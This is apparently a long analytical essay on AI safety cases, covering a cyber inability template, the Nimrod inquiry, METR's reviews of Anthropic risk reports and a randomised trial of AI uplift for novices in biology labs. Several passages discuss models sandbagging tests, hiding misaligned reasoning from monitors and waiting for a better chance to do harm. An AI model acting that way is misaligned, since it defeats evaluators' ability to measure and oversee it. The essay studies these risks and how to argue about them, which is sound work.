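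Each premise that Carlsmith added to his argument for catastrophe lowered the estimated risk, but each claim added to an argument for safety makes that argument more likely to fail. If a safety case needs seven independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95^7, or about 70%. If any of them is false, the case no longer establishes that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe for reasons the case doesn't include.

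The simplest argument is inability, which means that the system can't do the harmful thing even with no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers were largely relying on this argument, often without saying so. An inability argument depends entirely on the model's lack of skill and gives no credit to network defenders, costs or a lack of motive. It can therefore be too strict about a skilled model that could do little damage in practice, and too lenient when tests have missed a model's skill.

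### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, propose a template that a developer could use to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. They start from a broad claim and break it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They offer the template as a proof of concept and say some of its claims could turn out to be false.

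The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they have to monitor use of the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The template lists two defeaters for this part: harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Developers can't effectively withdraw an open model, because anyone may have copied it.

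For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable type of attacker. The developer should look for all unacceptable scenarios but has to test only those that need the least sophisticated capabilities.

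Nobody can safely test an AI on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises in which the AI has to find a hidden string of text in a target system. One set tests whether it can discover flaws and another whether it can exploit them. To set the pass marks, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices would do with only an internet search. One defeater at this step is that evaluators may choose tasks they expect the model to fail, since a failure lets the release go ahead. Another is that adding up scores can miss what the skills achieve together.

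The developer then tests the model working alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. A low score is good evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the testers tried seriously to elicit it and the model wasn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful attacks should reveal most hidden skill. But a government may have better examples than the developer, and fine-tuning sometimes fails to bring out an ability. As a partial answer, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds, so that a model somewhat better than its score is still not dangerous.

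If the scores are low enough, the argument proceeds from them to its main claim. The model fails the proxy tasks, so it can't help the non-expert, so no conventional attack is a serious concern, and monitoring deals with the rest.

### Untested barriers in the template

The weakest step is probably the inference from the easiest scenarios to the harder ones. Goemans and colleagues say that if a model can't enable the basic scenarios, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. This would follow if every hard attack required all the skills of an easy one, but what is hard for people isn't always hard for AI. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of Rodriguez and colleagues' hardest challenges while failing most of the easier ones.

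The attacker's skill causes a similar problem. A non-expert may get nothing from a model because he can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, while an expert can discard the bad ones in seconds. A test of the non-expert would then show no uplift even if the model cut the expert's work from 100 hours to 10. The barrier is the non-expert's lack of knowledge, so it doesn't limit what an expert can do with the model.

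The template also measures uplift by whether an attacker moves up a tier. Suppose a criminal attacks 100 targets a year and succeeds against 2% of them. If an AI lets him attack 1,000 a year at the same success rate, he has 20 victims a year instead of 2, but he hasn't moved up a tier. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and list larger or more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

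The template leaves three claims of completeness as assumptions without evidence. The claim that conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks is true by definition. The other two, which could be false, are that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and that low effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. People are bad at noticing what such diagrams omit, as the fault-tree experiments showed. The template also assumes that many acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total, which a developer who approves them one at a time may never check.

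*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind such tests at Google DeepMind, which is that if the company's own staff can't cause simulated harm with a model, an outsider can't cause actual harm with it. The paper calls this argument naive unless the company allows for other factors, such as an attacker who puts in much more effort.

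An inability argument also stops holding when models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, citing the model's powerful capabilities. A developer that decides a model is too capable to release without such safeguards has to show that they work, and an earlier model's failure on a hacking test does not help show this.

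### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

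According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, and few knew it existed.

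The people responsible widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Even a spotless record of that length is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an accident with a 9.5% chance of happening each year still has a 5% chance of not happening in 30 years. The evidence is weaker still for an aircraft that is wearing out. The Nimrod's record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal.

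Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general tended to be self-fulfilling, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her main objections, since people assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says research has shown that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. This fits Koehler's finding about tasks that make people treat a hypothesis as true.

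Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper during the debate over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called this a bold statement. The comparison proves little, because governments are more likely to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous. The Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can fail, but it is also limited evidence, because inquiries don't cover the accidents that good safety cases prevent. Haddon-Cave himself considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

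### Remedies

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind their authors that the job is to manage risk. He wanted them to be short and written in-house, together with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also agreed with two engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that the authors should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe.

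Defeaters build the same change of attitude into the structure of the argument. But a developer can write down a defeater and do nothing about it, just as someone writing a threat model can name a barrier without estimating it. Goemans and colleagues leave several of their defeaters unanswered, including the developer's reluctance to shut a model down, and say that a full safety case would have to address them. They also want developers to work out which defeaters matter most.

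In independent challenge, someone other than the safety case's author looks for its flaws. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a model's safeguards from the people who build them, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. The attackers should get advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to compensate for the greater effort a real adversary might make. A more demanding version is the counter-case, in which a second team makes the strongest argument it can that the system is unsafe. Unlike defeaters, which usually respond to claims already in the safety case, a counter-case can start from a hazard the author never considered, which is what the Nimrod's safety case needed.

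Goemans and colleagues also suggest attaching a probability to each claim and calculating the confidence in the conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment.

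There isn't much evidence for the other remedies either, or for safety cases in general. Sujan and colleagues (2016) noted a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators, and *Safety Cases*, a later review of the research, found that their effectiveness was still largely unknown. The best support for defeaters may be Koriat's experiment on writing down reasons against an answer, but its participants, unlike developers writing a safety case, had no product to release.

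One encouraging case of independent challenge comes from AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on drafts of Anthropic's argument for safety. An earlier version of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Outside criticism clearly improved the document. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the exercise can't show whether a reviewer would have stopped an unsafe release.

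### When a company can't rule a capability out

Test results are often inconclusive, and the decision about safeguards then depends on who has the burden of proof. Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind introduces safeguards against misuse only if it identifies a dangerous capability. Anthropic's stricter rule in May 2025 required more protection for a model that reached a threshold and also for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. An inconclusive result would therefore lead to stronger safeguards under Anthropic's rule but not under Google DeepMind's.

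Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Activating them early also gave Anthropic practice at running the safeguards before they became essential, and the company could remove them if later tests showed the model was safe without them.

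The new protections included classifiers, filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic later disclosed that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges over those eleven months. Anyone who assumed during that time that the filters covered all use of the models was relying on protection that was missing for these users.

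OpenAI made a similar decision. *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, reports that in June 2025 the company expected its next generation of models to reach the high-risk classification in its safety framework. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies stopped relying on an inability argument before anyone had shown it was false.

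Anthropic has been slower to do this for its higher biology threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, also placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty, and named rare expert talent as the limiting factor. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic kept its expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5 anyway.

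In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. The system card describes an exercise in which people used the model on two scientific problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. That is 120 hours at eight hours a day, while participants in the exercise judged what was possible in 16 hours. The model was also bad at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

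The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also wasn't convinced that "this methodology will catch that day in advance" when a model does make the jump. This criticism is serious because, if nobody says beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold, each modest improvement looks too small to matter, and the people who judge it are the ones who want to release the model. Righetti's laboratory threshold avoids this problem because it specifies the effect that a randomised trial would have to find. The time limit is another weakness, since low feasibility after 16 hours is only moderate evidence about a weapons programme that could work for months and correct the model's mistakes.

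Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can overcome this barrier in chemistry, but estimating its strength would require knowing how many others tried and failed. Growing a virus also takes different skills.

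### Which barriers outside reviewers discounted

METR's review of the 2025 pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable for this, couldn't hide what it was doing and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could automate scientific research. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, but gave several of the inhibiting factors less weight than Anthropic had.

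| Barrier Anthropic relied on | Its reason | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks | It makes clear errors on long tasks and falls for simple tricks | Falling for tricks is barely evidence of unreliability |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning | It leaves signs when it attempts complex tasks | Simple reasoning about bad goals may never appear in writing |
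| Opus 4 has little to gain from hiding its abilities | It would get fewer chances to do harm | It could mislead researchers and wait for a better chance |
| Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher | A survey of 16 staff | The answers were too coarse, and staff may misjudge AI's effects |
| AI research gives early warning for other sciences | Anthropic understands it best | Probably true, but it needs an argument and evidence |
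| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research | The same survey | Partial automation could also speed up progress dangerously |

METR's main disagreement in 2025 was about hidden reasoning. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works as a barrier only if the model has to write down what it is planning. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests revealing it. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. The monitoring barrier therefore depended somewhat on the barrier of limited capabilities, and a more capable model would weaken both.

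The survey in the 2026 report is a clearer example of overreliance. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another, so the company relied mainly on its own employees' opinions. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which is far from a very low risk, they would all have chosen that answer.

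Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can only lower the result, because an employee who misread the question and gave the lowest answer would not have been contacted.

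METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a relevant science. Relying on those months of public use resembles the argument that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long, but the evidence is better here because many people were trying to get as much work out of the model as they could, and the automation of a whole field would be hard to miss. METR also applied the conclusion only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

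These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review. It made no redactions, but METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

METR's point about partial automation soon became important. In September 2026, Anthropic supported its judgement on Opus 5.5 partly by saying that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. By Mowshowitz's account, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. If the threshold is a doubling,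 METR's estimate can't rule out that Anthropic has already passed it. In May 2025, similar uncertainty about biology had been enough for Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards.

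## Controlled trials of whether AI skill becomes practical help

Righetti's laboratory threshold depends on how many more people can do the work once they have AI, which only a randomised trial can measure. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was one of its two senior authors. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the main tasks. Because the models of the time beat most experts on written biology tests, some people concluded from this result that practical skill must be a strong barrier. A reanalysis in November 2026 suggests that bad advice from the models partly explains the result.

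### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and about 81% were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet with AI blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial didn't test the classifiers as a barrier.

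Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task, but no protocol and no technical help from staff. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, also gives the rates for each task.

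| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

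AI helped most clearly with cell culture. People who had AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025).

I would be wrong to call this conclusive, and so would anyone else.

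The team compared results on four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If AI made no difference to any of the tasks, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 would still be about 19%. The team also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would have given weaker results.

### What nine completions can rule out

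Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have decided which group had the higher completion rate. If two more people with AI had finished, the rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without.

The interval for the risk ratio is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2).

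The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. AI changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That excludes anything like the 21.6-point rise the team had planned for, and even the top of the interval is below Righetti's threshold of an additional 10% of people. The comparison isn't exact, because the threshold concerns science and engineering graduates, most of the participants were still students, and the virus in the trial is generally simpler to make than influenza. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models had not crossed the threshold.

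A rise of 6.9 points would still double the number of novices who could do the work. In Righetti's risk model, that would double the estimated risk from novices, other things being equal. An assessor who enters "no effect" in such a model because the trial found no significant effect assumes a stronger barrier than the data support.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of at least some benefit. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, once completion rates had turned out to be low, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result. I think the two results together probably indicate a modest benefit.

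People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger with AI than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons mostly count the same people again. The result also depends on where the steps fall. The team had registered an intermediate milestone for virus production in advance, and 13.0% of people with AI reached it, compared with 13.2% of those without. A model of how far each person got is a better summary, and its estimated probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

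The results also illustrate that barriers can be correlated. In the internet group, 9 people managed virus production and 14 managed molecular cloning. If these successes were independent, about two people would have managed both, but at least five did. In the AI group, the expected number was also about two, and at least four managed both. People who are good at one task are evidently more likely to be good at the next, so a threat model that multiplied the separate success rates would underestimate how many novices can complete all the tasks.

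### How the trial differed from an attack

Some conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants attempt each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

Other conditions made success harder than it would be for a patient attacker. Participants couldn't ask another person for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The trial gives no way to tell whether these conditions matter more than the ones that made success easier.

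Some people also didn't make full use of the models. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, which might have helped them identify problems. However, heavier users did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

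A member of the trial team points out, in a post on the trial's policy lessons published by METR (2026), that such a trial measures a model's ability in combination with its users' ability to exploit it. If users get better at exploiting the model, or somebody builds tools that make this easier, the same model could provide more uplift than the trial found.

### The reanalysis

Molecular cloning was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Advice ought to matter a lot in this task, because participants have to work out on a computer which materials to combine, and by what method, before they start at the bench. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), part of a team from SecureBio and RAND, used laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts to find out where people with AI had gone wrong.

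In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task, and Hong and colleagues had coded 56 of them as requesting the right materials. Only 12 went on to succeed. The success rate at the hands-on step therefore appeared to be 12 out of 56, or 21%, and lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a right combination with the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose attempt could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. The new coding therefore reduces the number who failed at the bench from 44 to 17, and the other 31 who failed had gone wrong before they began.

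The 41% is probably a high estimate for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and so better at lab work as well. With only 29 people, the 95% interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%.

If perfect advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, a 41% success rate would have meant about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. If the 31 people who had gone wrong were only half as likely as the others to succeed at the bench, the total would have been about 18, or 24%. Bad advice therefore lowered the success rate substantially, but most people would have failed even with a perfect plan.

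These recoded figures cover only the AI group. They show that people with AI often had bad plans, but not that AI made their plans worse than the internet would have. To find that out, someone would have to check the internet group's notebooks in the same way. Fourteen people in that group succeeded, so at least 14 had a workable plan. If 20 did, people with AI made better plans but then did worse in the lab. If 40 did, people with AI made worse plans. Recoding can't change the trial's main result, because it only affects where people failed, not how many succeeded.

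Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so future trials could find more uplift. If they do, part of the apparent skill barrier was a weakness of the 2025 models, and a safety case that cited the trial as evidence of a lasting barrier would be relying on one that had already begun to disappear.

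Better advice doesn't guarantee better results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan molecular cloning, not whether they improve outcomes in the lab. Its simulator reports only the first error that would block an experiment, so a model that corrects that error might still fail at a later step.

Both organisations behind this evidence have a stake in the answer. SecureBio builds biology benchmarks, and the trial had cast doubt on how much high scores matter in practice. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies would presumably welcome a small effect, although the Forum had no authority over the design. These interests are good reasons to recode the internet group's notebooks, though they don't show that anybody got the numbers wrong.

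### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much AI can help depends on what makes the work hard. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI matters a great deal if the hard part is finding information, but much less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice. The reanalysis adds that the hard part may instead be knowing whether the information is right.

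Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues from history that the need for tacit knowledge has held back weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Soviet institute sent extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the weapon's designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

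She gives more examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. When the Soviet Union opened a facility called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists and had weapons scientists train them, but the virologists still needed about five years to develop the expertise. American weapons scientists told her that they had needed about two decades. By her count, only those two states have succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was rather limited.

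She argues that individuals hold some of this knowledge, perhaps without realising it, and that teams hold the rest, which disappears when they break up. Written instructions, including an AI's, can't transfer either kind. She also argues that people without expertise can't tell when the AI is wrong. The notebooks from the Active Site trial support this, since 31 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials ended up with a plan that could not have worked.

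The history is strong evidence that military programmes were hard, but it applies less directly to the attackers in current threat models. Those programmes had to produce a weapon in bulk, keep it stable and find a way to disperse it, whereas the small groups Righetti describes are trying to start an epidemic. The programmes also predate modern AI, so while they show that the barrier was high, we need other evidence to tell how far AI lowers it.

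In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a former Soviet weapons scientist who said that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked him to go through the stages one at a time, and at each he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way. These scientists seem to have neglected the barriers even though they knew them best. However, support theory predicts that listing obstacles will lower an estimate whether or not it was too high, so their revised answers weren't necessarily better.

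SecureBio replies that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They estimate weeks to months for following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures, months to years for adapting a procedure to local conditions, and years of experience for diagnosing an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so it is a mistake to rely on inexperience for security.

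Their estimates come from SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They also cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Many people do learn laboratory skills, but most of those counted here had teachers.

The internet group in the Active Site trial is better evidence, because its members had no supervision and no AI. More than half of them succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But fewer than one in five managed molecular cloning or virus production, and 93% failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. So people can learn some basic skills within weeks, but most still find it hard to combine several of them.

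A barrier that stops 93% of people may still be inadequate if enough people try. At the internet group's success rate, about 66,000 of every million similar novices could complete the core tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Most of them would not want to hurt anyone, and completing the tasks falls well short of making a weapon, but a safety case needs more than evidence that most novices fail.

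Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attack requires it. The trial can't settle this because it used a harmless virus, and researchers have good reasons not to run or publish an experiment that would settle it.

### Trials of written work

Before the Active Site trial, researchers mostly tested uplift with written tasks. In RAND's 2024 study, people planned a hypothetical attack with or without a chatbot, and the two groups' plans were about equally unworkable. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's study that year used a version with fewer safeguards and recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.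 Los Alamos National Laboratory later ran a hands-on pilot with ten employees, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Newer models have produced much larger effects on written work. In a 2026 trial with eight sets of biology questions, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models alone, so they must have missed some of the good advice the models could give. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals were a weak barrier for them.

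In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AI also helped experts. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a written protocol task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. Experts already have many of the manual skills that novices lack, so better plans could help them more than novices in practice, but there is no comparable laboratory trial with experts.

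Effects rose from small in 2024 to large in 2026, but the studies used different tasks and different people, so the rise doesn't predict what will happen in the laboratory. It does mean that the null result for laboratory work comes from a period when the models were considerably worse at the written part, which can hold people back, as the cloning task showed.

### Software developers

Software is a useful comparison because manual skill can't be the obstacle. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

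A model can therefore do well on tests and still fail to help, even with tasks that involve no laboratory work. The developers had the expertise to recognise bad advice, but checking and correcting it took time. Their mistaken impressions are another reason to distrust staff surveys like the one Anthropic used to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI, because many developers avoided the study or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was nearly doubling the pace of AI research inside Anthropic, though this is a different measure in a different workplace. The 19% slowdown found in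 the original trial is probably no longer a barrier with current tools.

The follow-up also shows a problem for future trials in biology, which need people who work without AI. Such people become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines for its internet group, and four of the group's 76 members still reported using AI occasionally. A group without AI is the right comparison for measuring what AI adds, but it is becoming less representative of how people work.

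### Trials and release schedules

Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, according to the post published by METR. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis in November 2026. By then, developers had released several more generations of models. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one.

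The trial's $1.9 million cost falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, but the trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The post recommends running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests that companies use in between still predict practical uplift. It also recommends starting trials with experts now, since teams of experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

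This schedule only makes sense if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a trial finds more uplift than expected. The developer of a closed model can do that, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. An open-weight developer would need the trial results before release, because it can't strengthen the safeguards afterward.

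## What capability tests show about barriers

Between trials, companies and governments rely mostly on capability tests. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. An argument that the model is unable to do the task has to rest on a failure, which is stronger evidence the better the testers elicited the model's abilities.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack. If a capable model would pass their test 95% of the time and an incapable one never would, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If their setup is so poor that even a capable model would pass only 40% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 37.5%, so they learn very little.

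A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete one called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure was hardly any evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

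### How testers can raise a score

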